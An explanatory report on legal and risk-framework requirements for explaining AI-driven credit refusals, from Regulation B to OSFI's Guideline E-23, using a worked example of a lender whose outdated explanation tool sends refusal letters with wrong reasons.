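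Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must reflect factors the lender actually considered, and the lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. So if a lender's model penalised applications made at 3 a.m., the lender would have to disclose the time of application whenever it was a principal reason. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

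The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance agency, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for credit decisions even when they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding the algorithm does not excuse a failure to do so. In a 2023 circular, the agency warned lenders against picking the closest reason on its sample form when that was not the real reason.

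The agency has withdrawn both circulars. Its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, gives 12 May 2025 as the date for the first, and Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting firm, lists the second among the 67 documents withdrawn together. The underlying duty did not depend on the circulars, which only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal does not permit lenders to send vague reasons, although the federal agency may now be less likely to pursue those that do.

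Colorado and California are adding their own rules. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it. According to Greenberg Traurig, a deployer must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and tell people how to request more information, such as the types and sources of data. People can also ask for human review and for inaccurate data to be corrected. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces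 Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, including lending, to explain the logic and outcome on request. However, the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of a lender's data.

### The same refusal in four places

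The applicant's file still shows the £6,000 car loan, so it lists debts of £18,000 instead of the correct £12,000. That applicant would fare quite differently under these rules.

| Where | What the lender must send unasked | What the applicant can ask for | Would the £18,000 come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | General information about automated decisions when it collects the data | An explanation of the assessment, a copy of their data, human review | Yes, if the applicant asks |
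| UK | Information about the decision | The logic involved, a copy of their data, human intervention | Yes, if the applicant asks |
| US, federal law | The principal reasons, or notice of the right to them | The reasons; a free credit report if the lender relied on one | Only if the error is in the credit report |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A description of the decision and the system's role | Types and sources of data, correction, human review | Not necessarily |

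An American refusal would probably give a reason such as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from Regulation B's sample form. It would arrive promptly and explain specifically and accurately why the model produced 30%, but it would not show the applicant that the lender had counted a loan they had already repaid. A European applicant could find the error, but only by making a request that many people do not know they can make. A lender operating in several countries could solve both problems by including the main reasons and the recorded figures in every refusal letter.

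None of these regimes clearly requires the lender to tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debts had been £5,000 lower, though the CJEU's suggestion comes closest. Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to plan has influenced the law less than the argument that they need them to contest decisions.

### Lawful explanations that tell people little

Several papers published in 2026 argue that an organisation can comply with these duties and still leave people no better off. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. He points out that the Consumer Credit Directive does not define "logic", so a lender could offer anything from a statement that it used AI to a page of equations. He expects lenders to give the least explanation that satisfies both their lawyers and their engineers. Most explanation methods were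 built to help engineers improve models, and in the studies he cites, even lawyers did not know how to interpret the output.

Górski proposes requiring a justification as well. He compares the lender to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge must set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the outcome, and cannot just write that the expert has decided the case. On this view, the lender should tell the applicant that debt contributed most to the refusal, and also explain why it is reasonable and lawful to refuse someone with their debts and income.

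This would bring the law closer to the ethical argument from respect, which also requires grounds the applicant could accept as fair. But a lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what its model did. An appeal court can at least review a judge's reasons and overturn the judgment if they are bad. A justification is therefore useful only in addition to a truthful account of the decision, which the words "actually applied" already require. Górski's evidence also comes largely from lawyers and other professionals, so it does not show what declined borrowers would think of either kind of letter.

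Accurate advice about what to change can also fail. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a refused applicant her account balance is too low. She assumes a higher balance will be enough and saves for two years to reach the target, but the model also uses age, so the advice may no longer hold. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals that had more than one cause. If an applicant's high debts and short employment history were each enough for a refusal, a letter that names only the debts is true, but the applicant can pay them off and be refused again. The paper found this problem even in simple rule systems that anyone can read, so a more interpretable model would not solve it. American lenders are somewhat better protected against this mistake because they must disclose every principal reason.

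Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They argue that the usual explanations cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd and may well expose a fault in the model, but it shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere among similar cases, as most models do. The refusal itself may still be correct. They prove versions of this result for three common kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, and the results hold even if the applicant's intuitions about lending are right.

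They propose three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a reason, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is proof that an input was wrong. If the lender's model would approve the applicant with debts of £12,000, and the applicant can prove that this is the true figure, the lender has no reason to stand by the refusal. The applicant might also have evidence of relevant facts that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

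The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between models that are equally accurate overall. Such models can disagree about individuals because developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model. Suppose the lender trained 100 such models, and 70 declined the applicant while 30 approved. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to disclose such figures. The applicant could then see how much the decision depended on chance, but the split is weaker evidence than a wrong debt figure, because the 70 models that declined may be right.

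Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts, and recital 71 calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. They would also let applicants test a limited number of alternative figures on the model themselves. This goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the Court let the company choose which variation to describe. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that access to the model could reveal trade secrets. They reply that an organisation that cannot afford to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

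## How risk frameworks turn the principle into questions

Laws set out what the lender owes a declined applicant, but they give little guidance on judging whether its explanations are good enough. Organisations mostly judge this by taking a list of questions from a risk framework, a standard or a regulator and answering it for each AI system. A reviewer then decides whether the answers are adequate. The lists overlap heavily, but some require only a "yes", others require a written procedure, and a few require test results.

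### NIST's outcome and its four principles

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework consists largely of outcomes, which are short statements of what an organisation should achieve. The outcome on explainability, MEASURE 2.9, is that the organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output in context. Almost any organisation could claim to do that. The useful detail is in the Playbook, a voluntary companion to the framework in which NIST suggests actions for each outcome.

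For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests using an inherently interpretable model where possible. It warns that explanations of complex systems may be inaccurate, so organisations should test them before deployment for properties including fidelity (how closely the explanation matches what the model did), consistency and resistance to manipulation. NIST also recommends asking users and the people a system may affect whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Under a neighbouring outcome, it suggests keeping statistics on complaints and on how often staff override the system.

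The Playbook also contains questions to answer in writing. The lender would record how explainable its credit model needs to be, given the model's purpose, and how often it will check that the model is still explainable. NIST sets no pass mark, so if the lender found that its explanations matched the model in 80% of cases, it would have to decide for itself whether that was enough.

A NIST report from 2021, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is more helpful on what the tests should establish:

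- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system reached the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can satisfy one of these principles and fail another. A letter that cites the applicant's debts as the reason may be clear but wrong about the model. A printout of 200 correct attributions would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Knowledge limits are the easiest to overlook because they concern cases where the system should give no answer. If the lender built its model on borrowers with long credit histories, a newcomer to the country may need a human decision more than an explanation of the model's 30%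 figure. Under a separate outcome in the framework, MAP 2.2, NIST expects organisations to document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output.

The framework's revision may leave this material largely unchanged. NIST says the White House directed it, in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, none of which bears directly on MEASURE 2.9.

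### Standards, questionnaires and guidance

Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and information for interested parties. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that the standard governs whether an organisation has a procedure, not what its model does when tested. If the lender bought a model from a certified supplier, the certificate would be evidence of orderly management, but not that the model's explanations were correct. ISO/IEC's 2025 technical specification on explainability describes methods for meeting the aims of different groups, which could help the lender choose how to produce an explanation.

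The European Commission's expert group turned its ethics guidelines into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) reproduces several ALTAI questions. One is whether the organisation has assessed how far people can understand the system's decisions. Another is whether it has a way to tell users the reasons and criteria behind the outcomes. The organisation assesses itself, and it can answer "yes" to the first question even if it found that people understood very little.

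Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments complete for automated decision systems, turns answers into a score. Some answers add risk points, such as saying that the algorithm is hard to explain. Others earn mitigation points, and one of the questions Lee and colleagues took from the assessment is whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions when required. Under the scoring rules in use in 2025, a department that earned at least 80% of the mitigation points could deduct 15% from its risk score. The result placed the system in one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at the higher ones. A system that scored 55% would drop from the third level to the second after the deduction. Answering "yes" to the question about reasons could therefore help reduce a department's duties, regardless of the quality of those reasons.

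The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote its guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, what the organisation did to make it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what impact it may have. Lenders tend to think only of the rationale. Only the data explanation would reveal the mistake in the applicant's debt figure.

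The ICO's *Policies and procedures* covers what an organisation should write down. Someone should be responsible for the policy on explanations and have set checks to carry out. The organisation should assess explainability before work on a system begins, and record why it chose its model. It should also keep an audit trail of the explanations it gives, with details such as a reference number and a time stamp. An organisation that buys a system remains responsible for making sure the supplier has taken the necessary steps. This is mostly paperwork, but the audit trail lets a reviewer check the letter an applicant actually received.

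Two UK government documents show how much the form of the questions matters. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026 for public bodies, includes open questions. Teams must say who needs an explanation of a particular output and, if anyone does, answer "what does a good explanation look like?", which takes more than a "yes". The *AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, is a self-assessment with answers such as "yes, for all" and "yes, for some". It has several questions about documentation but none about explaining an output, so an organisation could give the best possible answer throughout without being able to explain a single decision.

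### How CSIRO built its question bank

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to combine the main lists into one in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024). From a review of 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk, they chose five that were well known, contained actual questions and represented different regions or a leading company: NIST's framework, the EU list, Canada's assessment, an assurance framework from the state of New South Wales, and Microsoft's guide to impact assessment.

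The five frameworks yielded 382 questions. The team merged those on similar topics, which left 293, and published that version as *QB4AIRA* in 2023. After trying it out, they revised the bank to 245 questions in 26 categories. They had also added questions on requirements from two newer texts that the bank did not yet cover, 22 from ISO/IEC 42001 and ten from the EU AI Act.

The questions are grouped under the eight principles of Australia's 2019 ethics code. Between the two versions, questions on human, social and environmental wellbeing fell from 71 to 14, while those on accountability rose from 36 to 57, largely because of the ISO standard. Transparency and explainability hardly changed, from 30 to 32. Contestability had four questions in both versions, since most of the source frameworks did not treat it as a separate principle. The bank therefore has the same gap as its sources, with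 fewer than 2% of its 245 questions covering whether people can challenge a decision.

The questions have three levels. Level 1 questions are broad and meant for executives, level 2 questions are for managers, and level 3 questions are for the people who build the system. The answers at the lower levels are supposed to combine into a rough measure for the question above them. Each question also belongs to a stage in the system's life, from planning to operation, so a team doesn't have to answer questions about monitoring before it has built the system.

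That last feature came out of the first trial, in 2023, which covered eight projects at an Australian research organisation. For each project, the researchers picked three to five questions per principle and held a 90-minute interview, mostly with the people leading the work. They returned some months later with more detailed questions. They rated each risk by probability and impact on a three-by-three grid. Accountability was rated worst, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. Transparency and explainability also carried significant risks, mostly because teams could not explain outcomes clearly enough. Contestability seemed to be a low risk, which is unsurprising for early research projects with few outside users to complain.

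Interviewees said the question bank had too many questions for some systems, and that some questions did not suit the stage their project had reached. But it did make them think of things they had missed. For example, the leader of a drug discovery project had not considered who would own chemical formulas stored in university repositories. The interviews are decent evidence that people can use the bank and benefit from it, but much weaker evidence that it finds the most important risks, because the researchers reported no comparison with another method and no later check on which risks materialised. They also note that the project leaders knew their systems well enough to answer questions at every level, which may not be true in a company where each person knows only one part.

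In the second study, from April 2023 to April 2024, the researchers worked with investors who wanted to judge how responsibly companies use AI. They engaged 28 companies that build or use AI, asked each one five to ten questions adapted to its business, and put 42 of the bank's questions into an assessment for investors. The investors wanted a headline question for each principle, plainer wording, and instructions for judging the answers. The researchers added the headline questions to the main bank, but so far they have written instructions only for the investors' version.

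### One question, from the executive to the developer

Lee and colleagues use explainability to illustrate the levels. Their example starts at level 1 with the question "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" The lender's chief executive might see that a refusal letter is in plain English and answer "yes".

The level 2 question is whether the team designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start. The manager in charge of the credit model could answer "yes" because the project plan had a section on explanations. At level 3, the developer has to say whether the team researched and tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. The developer can support this answer by running a simple points score and the chosen model on the same past loans and recording how many defaults each would have missed. The executive could then see what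 the lender gains from the less interpretable model.

However, the executive's question is about what people understand, while the manager's and the developer's are about how the team built the model. Even if a developer chose the simplest model that works, the letters may baffle everyone who reads them. The manager's and developer's answers therefore cannot settle the executive's question, although the bank's structure suggests that they do.

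The wording at the top is also a problem. The users of the credit model are the lender's loan officers, so "all users" may not include the applicant. And anyone can understand the outcome "declined" without being given a reason. The lender would do better to ask whether declined applicants can say, after reading the letter, why the lender refused them and which facts they should check.

### What a "yes" can hide

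Suppose the lender uses a post hoc explanation tool to pick the main reason for each refusal and prints that reason in the letter. The developers set the tool up carefully when the model was new. A year later they retrained the model on recent loans, but nobody updated the tool. The letters are still prompt and in plain English, but their reasons come from the old version of the model.

The new model gives the applicant a 30% risk mainly because of the £18,000 of debts on file. The old one would have given more weight to their short time in their current job, so the letter gives that as the reason. The applicant knows they changed jobs recently and accepts the decision. They have no reason to look at the debt figure, so the lender's mistake about the car loan goes unnoticed.

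The lender's staff could all truthfully answer the standard questions by saying that the system produces reasons when required, the letter is easy to understand, and the team designed for interpretability from the start. These answers don't reveal the fault because they describe the lender's arrangements, and no one has compared a letter with the model that made the decision.

A validator could find the fault in a day or two by sampling 100 recent refusals and recalculating the main reasons from the live model. If 35 letters gave the wrong reason, the lender would know it had a serious problem. For the result to count as evidence, the file should show the date, the model version, who ran the check and the error rate the lender had agreed beforehand to accept. If the lender hasn't set that rate in advance, someone will be tempted to call 35 errors tolerable.

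The same approach works for other questions. Those below come from the bank or its first version, in shortened form.

| Question | A "yes" that shows little | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Can all users understand the outcome? | The letter is in plain English | What declined applicants said the letter meant, and what they would check |
| Can the system produce reasons when required? | Every letter contains a reason | A dated comparison of a sample of letters with the live model |
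| Did the team look for the simplest model? | Minutes of a design meeting | Results for a simple score and the chosen model on the same loans |
| Is there a process, planned or established, for challenging a decision? | An email address in the letter | Number of challenges, time taken to answer, and decisions reversed |

The last question is especially easy to satisfy, since an organisation can answer "yes" if it merely plans to have a process.

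Gathering this evidence costs money, and an organisation could not justify the expense for every question about every system. Participants in CSIRO's first trial similarly said that a subset of the questions would be enough for lower-risk systems. The lender should test the letters it sends to people it refuses, but can accept a plain "yes" for the tool that sorts its post.

### Criticisms of checklists

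The most common complaint about such lists is that they encourage box-ticking. Lee and colleagues accept that a bank of mainly yes/no questions risks a "checkbox mentality", in which organisations produce poor documents and processes just to say they exist. They reply that answers should come with evidence and some measure of quality, and they added measures to the investors' version to show how. But their examples for accountability include the number of AI risk metrics a company has and the percentage of AI roles it has defined. A company could quickly improve both figures without making any system safer or easier to explain. Their reply is right in principle, but it depends on choosing measures that would show poor results if the explanations were poor.

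Another complaint is that the scores are subjective. The CSIRO team found this fault in the frameworks they reviewed, and their own scoring method has it too. To check a high-risk system against the EU AI Act, they identify 21 requirements and give one point for each "yes". A score of 21 is full compliance, and anything from a threshold up to 20 is partial compliance. The organisation can choose the threshold. Every requirement has the same weight, so a system with no human oversight could get the same score as one missing from a public register. Adding up points may be a reasonable way to track progress, but it doesn't reliably show whether the organisation is breaking the law.

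Under the UK Government's toolkit, teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. One assessor might give the lender's misleading letters a 2 and a 3, for a score of 6, while another gives them a 4 and a 4, for a score of 16. To limit this variation, the toolkit attaches probabilities to the likelihood scores and recommends using past data, experiments and expert judgement. Its impact scale also has concrete markers, including a rise in complaints. However, complaints are a bad guide to this risk, because applicants who receive a plausible but false reason do not know they have anything to complain about.

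Organisations may also respond differently to the same score. The toolkit describes five levels of risk appetite. A department at the most cautious level avoids any project with an explainability risk, while one at the boldest level will accept a high risk if the benefits outweigh it. Some judgement is unavoidable because nobody can calculate how much a bad explanation matters, but a reviewer can at least dispute the judgement if the assessor has written down the reasons for the score.

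Many lists fail to separate explaining a system from documenting it. NIST's MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining, validating and documenting the model, and the first version of CSIRO's question bank turned all three into a single question. A lender with extensive documentation of its model would be inclined to answer "yes", even if nobody had properly explained a loan refusal. The later version improves on this with separate categories for transparency, explainability and communication. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separate explanation from communication, on the grounds that assessing them takes different methods.

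They also say that there are at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and that almost all of them only name risks. They add that NIST's framework, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers what an organisation does and not how its model behaves. This is a little unfair to NIST, whose Playbook does recommend testing explanations, though it leaves the organisation to choose the tests and the pass mark.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate their alternative by grading a language model on leaking personal data. They use published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never disclosed an email address when simply asked, but it did in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a disclosure and in 84% after seeing three. They convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 using fixed bands, and the worst severity determines the grade, here an E, the lowest. They avoid averaging because it would hide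 the conditions under which the model fails.

The lender could grade its letters similarly. If 5% of all letters named the wrong main reason, but 30% of those to self-employed applicants did, the grade should reflect the 30%. However, Galdon Clavell and colleagues have not done this for explanations. Their taxonomy has a category for transparency and explainability, but the five areas they have developed tests for do not include it. Their company, Eticas, sells AI audits and keeps most of its severity thresholds private, so outsiders cannot check whether those are sensible.

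In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that an assessment should cover both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, and that few existing tools cover both. They want outsiders to carry out the assessment, because an organisation assessing itself has a conflict of interest. In their method, assessors interview everyone from leaders to the people a system affects, examine the data, models and test results, and rate what they find against a table of good practice. They tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence that the method is usable and finds real problems.

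An outside assessor of this kind would have a fair chance of catching the lender's outdated tool, because comparing the letters with the model would be part of the job. But Kim and colleagues assume that a better process leads to a better system, a premise they consider widely accepted. They say that testing it would require following many systems over a long period.

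## Setting and checking explainability from design to retirement

The lender's letters went wrong because nobody had arranged to recheck them after the model changed. Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), organises its expectations by stage of a model's life, which helps show when to arrange such checks. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* was finalised in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It covers all kinds of models, from AI to formulas based on expert judgement.

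Firms that commented on the draft of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* asked for more guidance on explainability. The final guideline mentions explainability in its passages on a model's rationale, data, development, review and deployment, but not in those on monitoring or retirement. Amar Munipalle's claim, in the letter introducing the guideline, that OSFI added explainability "throughout the components of the model lifecycle" is therefore not quite right. The guideline's list of key terms also does not define explainability, so each institution has to write its own definition.

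### Deciding what the system must explain

Under E-23, every model has an owner, who coordinates its development, documentation and monitoring. The owner starts by setting out what the model is for and how the institution will use its outputs. For an AI model, the owner should also consider how much explainability that use requires, and whether an opaque model would need other controls.

At the lender, the owner is the head of consumer lending. Her note might say that the lender will decline anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, that applicants must be able to check and contest the reasons, and that loan officers must be able to spot an odd result. She should write this before the developers choose a model, so that the requirement can rule out unsuitable ones. After the developers have spent six months on a model, people will be tempted to adjust the requirement to suit it.

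OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, have identified four factors that determine the appropriate level of explainability: what the organisation has to explain, to whom, how material the use is, and how complex the model is. The appropriate level can differ within a single system. In lending, for example, an applicant needs the reasons for one refusal in plain words, while a validator needs to know how the model behaves across thousands of applications. The head of lending should therefore set a level for each audience.

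### How the risk tier affects the level

E-23 also requires institutions to give each model a risk rating, which corresponds to its risk tier. They base the rating partly on quantities such as the size of the loan portfolio, and partly on judgements about the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy, data and effects on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs, how senior its approver must be, and how closely staff monitor it.

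The rating reflects inherent risk, the risk before the institution applies any controls, so the lender couldn't move its credit model to a lower tier by adding an explanation tool. This approach is safer than Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, where being able to produce reasons can help a department lower its risk score.

Supervisors and firms disagree about how much a model's complexity should count towards its risk rating. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed that firms assess AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. In response, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial firms, warned against making complexity a primary driver of risk ratings. It argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how heavily the firm relies on it and the possible consequences. It also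 called complexity an unreliable measure that would not keep up with the technology.

ASIFMA's argument is partly right, although its members would save money under lighter rules. An applicant needs the same reasons for a refusal whether a short decision tree or a large neural network produced the 30% figure. This is consistent with E-23, in which OSFI lists purpose, autonomy, regulation and the effects on customers and stakeholders as grounds for varying explainability requirements. OSFI does not list complexity among these grounds, although it counts towards the risk rating.

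Complexity should still affect how much evidence the lender collects, because a post hoc explanation of a neural network needs testing, unlike a reason read straight from a short decision tree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed the irony that explainability becomes more relevant for the models that lack it. This is easier to accept given that the use determines what the lender must explain, and a complex model makes it more expensive to show that the explanation is true. The lender should include that expense when it compares models.

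### Choosing data that a letter can name

OSFI expects the data behind a model to be accurate, relevant, representative, lawful, traceable and timely. It says an important purpose of these properties is to make the model and its outputs more explainable. Of these, traceability matters most for the declined applicant. If the lender's records show that the £18,000 of debts came from a particular credit agency's file on a particular date, an employee can find the repaid car loan in minutes. If the records show only a total, the employee may be unable to say which debts it includes.

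Developers often transform data before they train a model. They might combine income, rent and debts into a single "affordability index", which may improve predictions but makes a poor reason for a refusal. An applicant who reads that their affordability index was 0.42 cannot tell whether that figure is wrong. Munipalle notes that institutions should understand how they capture their data and what transformations they apply before modelling.

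The lender could therefore keep a list of every input, with its source, its date, a plain name for use in letters, and the raw facts that go into it. The head of lending would remove any input the lender would be unwilling to name to an applicant, such as the time of day they applied. This is much easier before training, because removing an input afterwards means rebuilding the model.

### A requirement the validator can test

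E-23 asks institutions to set explainability requirements as part of their standards for developing models, but leaves the wording to them. "The model shall be explainable" would be useless, because the developers and the validator could disagree about whether the model met it and neither could prove the other wrong. The lender's version covers every application that the credit model declines:

- The letter names between one and four main reasons. Each is a fact in the applicant's file, and the letter gives the value the model used.
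- If the validator changes a named input to the middle value among approved applicants and leaves the other inputs alone, the predicted risk falls by at least two percentage points. No input missing from the letter produces a larger fall.
- If the validator reruns the explanation 100 times for the same application and the same version of the model, the top reason matches the letter at least 95 times.
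- The validator tests 200 refusals chosen at random. If more than four break any of these conditions, the lender does not use the model.

The first condition would expose the mistake in the applicant's file, because the letter would have to state that the model used debts of £18,000. The lender's software can check this condition on every letter, but the other conditions have to be checked on a sample of letters.

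The second condition tests whether the named reasons affected the score. It must compare them with the inputs the explanation leaves out, because many inputs have some effect. For example, the letter from the lender's outdated tool gave the applicant's short time in their job as the main reason. Changing that time to a typical value might lower the predicted risk from 30% to 27%, which would pass a test that only checks whether the score moves. But changing the debts to a typical value might lower it to 15%, so the letter fails the condition because it doesn't mention the debts.

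Some inputs normally change together, so changing only one in this test can create an applicant who is very unlikely to exist, such as someone with no debts and large monthly repayments. The model may behave strangely in such cases. The validator should record them separately and try changing the related inputs together.

The third condition is necessary because some explanation methods use random sampling and can give a different answer each time. It applies to each refusal rather than to the average because an average can hide letters whose main reason depended on chance. If the top reason matched the letter every time for 180 of the 200 refusals, but only half the time for the other 20, the average would be 95%.

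More reruns also make an inconsistent explanation less likely to pass by luck. With 20 reruns, a refusal would pass if the top reason matched at least 19 times. An explanation whose true rate of agreement was 90% would pass about 39% of the time. With 100 reruns, it would pass about 6% of the time. A points score that the lender can read directly will pass every time, since the same application always produces the same points.

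Another lender could reasonably choose figures other than two points, 95 matches and four failures, as long as it chooses them before seeing the results.

### Review, approval and signature

Under E-23, a model's reviewers must be independent of its developers. OSFI suggests that they evaluate how explainable the model's workings are for the intended use (the "how") and confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable" (the "why"). The lender's requirement covers only the "why", so its validator also needs a global explanation of the model to judge whether it would remain reliable when interest rates or employment change.

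OSFI says only that reviews "may include" these checks, so an institution could argue that it had followed the guideline without testing any explanations. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that decides who gets a loan.

The reviewer reports to an approver, who decides whether the institution may use the model. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. An opaque model can obtain a waiver this way. At the lender, the head of lending signs the requirement because she is responsible for the model's use. The validator signs the test results. The chief risk officer, who chairs the model risk committee, signs the approval and so accepts the residual risk. The developers supply evidence but do not sign off their own work.

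Munipalle says institutions should obtain approval before implementing a change to a model and again after each periodic review. The chief risk officer's approval should therefore list the versions of both the model and the explanation tool that the validator tested. If the lender had done this, someone would have noticed that the approval no longer applied when it retrained the model but kept the old tool.

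E-23's minimum contents for a model inventory include the model's version, reviewer, approver, limitations and next review date, but not its explanation method, level of explainability or test results. The lender could record these under limitations, where the guideline allows for additional requirements, but separate fields would be more useful because the lender could then list every system that used a popular explanation method if researchers found a fault in it.

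### From the test file to the letter

At deployment, OSFI expects institutions to review their explainability requirements and communicate explanations to "the appropriate stakeholders", who may not include applicants. E-23 defines a model stakeholder as someone involved in the model's life, use or governance, and its examples include developers, users and lawyers. Elsewhere it refers to effects on "customers and stakeholders", which suggests that customers are a separate group. This focus is understandable because OSFI supervises the soundness of financial institutions, but a lender that relied on E-23 alone could explain its model thoroughly to its own staff without explaining anything to the applicants it declined.

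Deployment also introduces faults that nobody could have found earlier. OSFI expects tests showing that the model works in the live environment, and the lender should test the letters there too. Its software has to convert each input's name into a phrase that applicants can understand. If the conversion table is misaligned by one row, the tool may correctly identify debts as the main reason while the letter gives the applicant's time in their job instead.

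The lender can best test the whole process by submitting 50 invented applications, each with an obvious reason for refusal, and having someone read the resulting letters. It should also check what loan officers see on their screens, because a screen may show only the first reason, or show the reasons without the values. Officers also need instructions, including which kinds of applicant the model handles badly and who should receive cases that look wrong.

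### Watching explanations after launch

OSFI's passage on monitoring covers performance, data, usage, outside software and other things that can change after launch. Institutions should set thresholds, plan for failures and report problems promptly. All of this concerns the model, but an explanation can deteriorate while the model's accuracy stays the same. With the lender's outdated tool, for example, the retrained model might predict defaults better than before, so a chart of its accuracy would not show that the letters were wrong.

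Other parts of E-23 narrow the gap. Modifying a model should prompt a new review, which may include explainability. The lender would then have had an occasion to test its letters after retraining. But changing only the explanation tool or the wording of the letters might not count as modifying the model.

The explanation tool is arguably a model itself. E-23 defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results, and Munipalle says that OSFI left the definition broad on purpose. A post hoc tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a score seems to fit. If so, the tool would need its own owner, risk rating and monitoring. OSFI does not say so, but the lender would be wise to treat the tool this way, because a fault in it could affect every refusal letter.

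Monitoring at the lender might look like this:

| What staff check | When | What prompts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Top reasons in 100 recent letters, compared with the live model | Monthly | More than five are wrong |
| Versions of the model and the explanation tool | At every release | Either differs from the approved version |
| Top reasons for a fixed set of 500 old applications | After any change to the model or tool | More than 25 change |
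| Share of all refusals that name each reason | Monthly | Any share moves by ten percentage points |
| Complaints, corrected files and decisions that officers overrule | Monthly | Several involve the same reason |

The threshold of five wrong letters is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If 2% of all letters were wrong, the proportion the lender allows in its first test, a sample of 100 would contain more than five wrong letters in fewer than 2% of months. If 10% were wrong, it would do so in about 94% of months. Checking only 20 letters would be a much weaker test, because if 5% of all letters were wrong, the sample would contain no errors more than a third of the time.

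The fixed set of old applications helps staff work out why the reasons have changed. Suppose the share of refusals that list debt as a reason rises from 40% to 55%. The letters may still be accurate if more people with high debts are applying. To check, staff can run the 500 old applications through the current system. If the reasons are the same as before, the applicants have probably changed. If the reasons differ, the model or the tool has changed, and staff can find out which by pairing the current tool with the previous model.

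The lender could also use the same set to check models that keep learning after launch. Munipalle says that institutions should set their own criteria for deciding when such a model has materially changed. Two versions can be equally accurate but refuse people for different reasons, so checking accuracy, as most institutions would, could miss a change. If the top reason changed for more than 5% of the fixed set, the lender could treat the change as material, which would require a new review and approval.

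Staff also need to know what to do when a check fails. If the model is sound and only the reasons are wrong, the lender could hold back its refusal letters for a few days while staff work out the reasons by hand. It should also write again to people who received a wrong reason. If it declines 1,000 applicants a month and 35% of the letters are wrong, each month of delay adds 350 people who need a second letter. An annual check would be cheap, but it could leave thousands of people with the wrong reason for their refusal.

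### After the model retires

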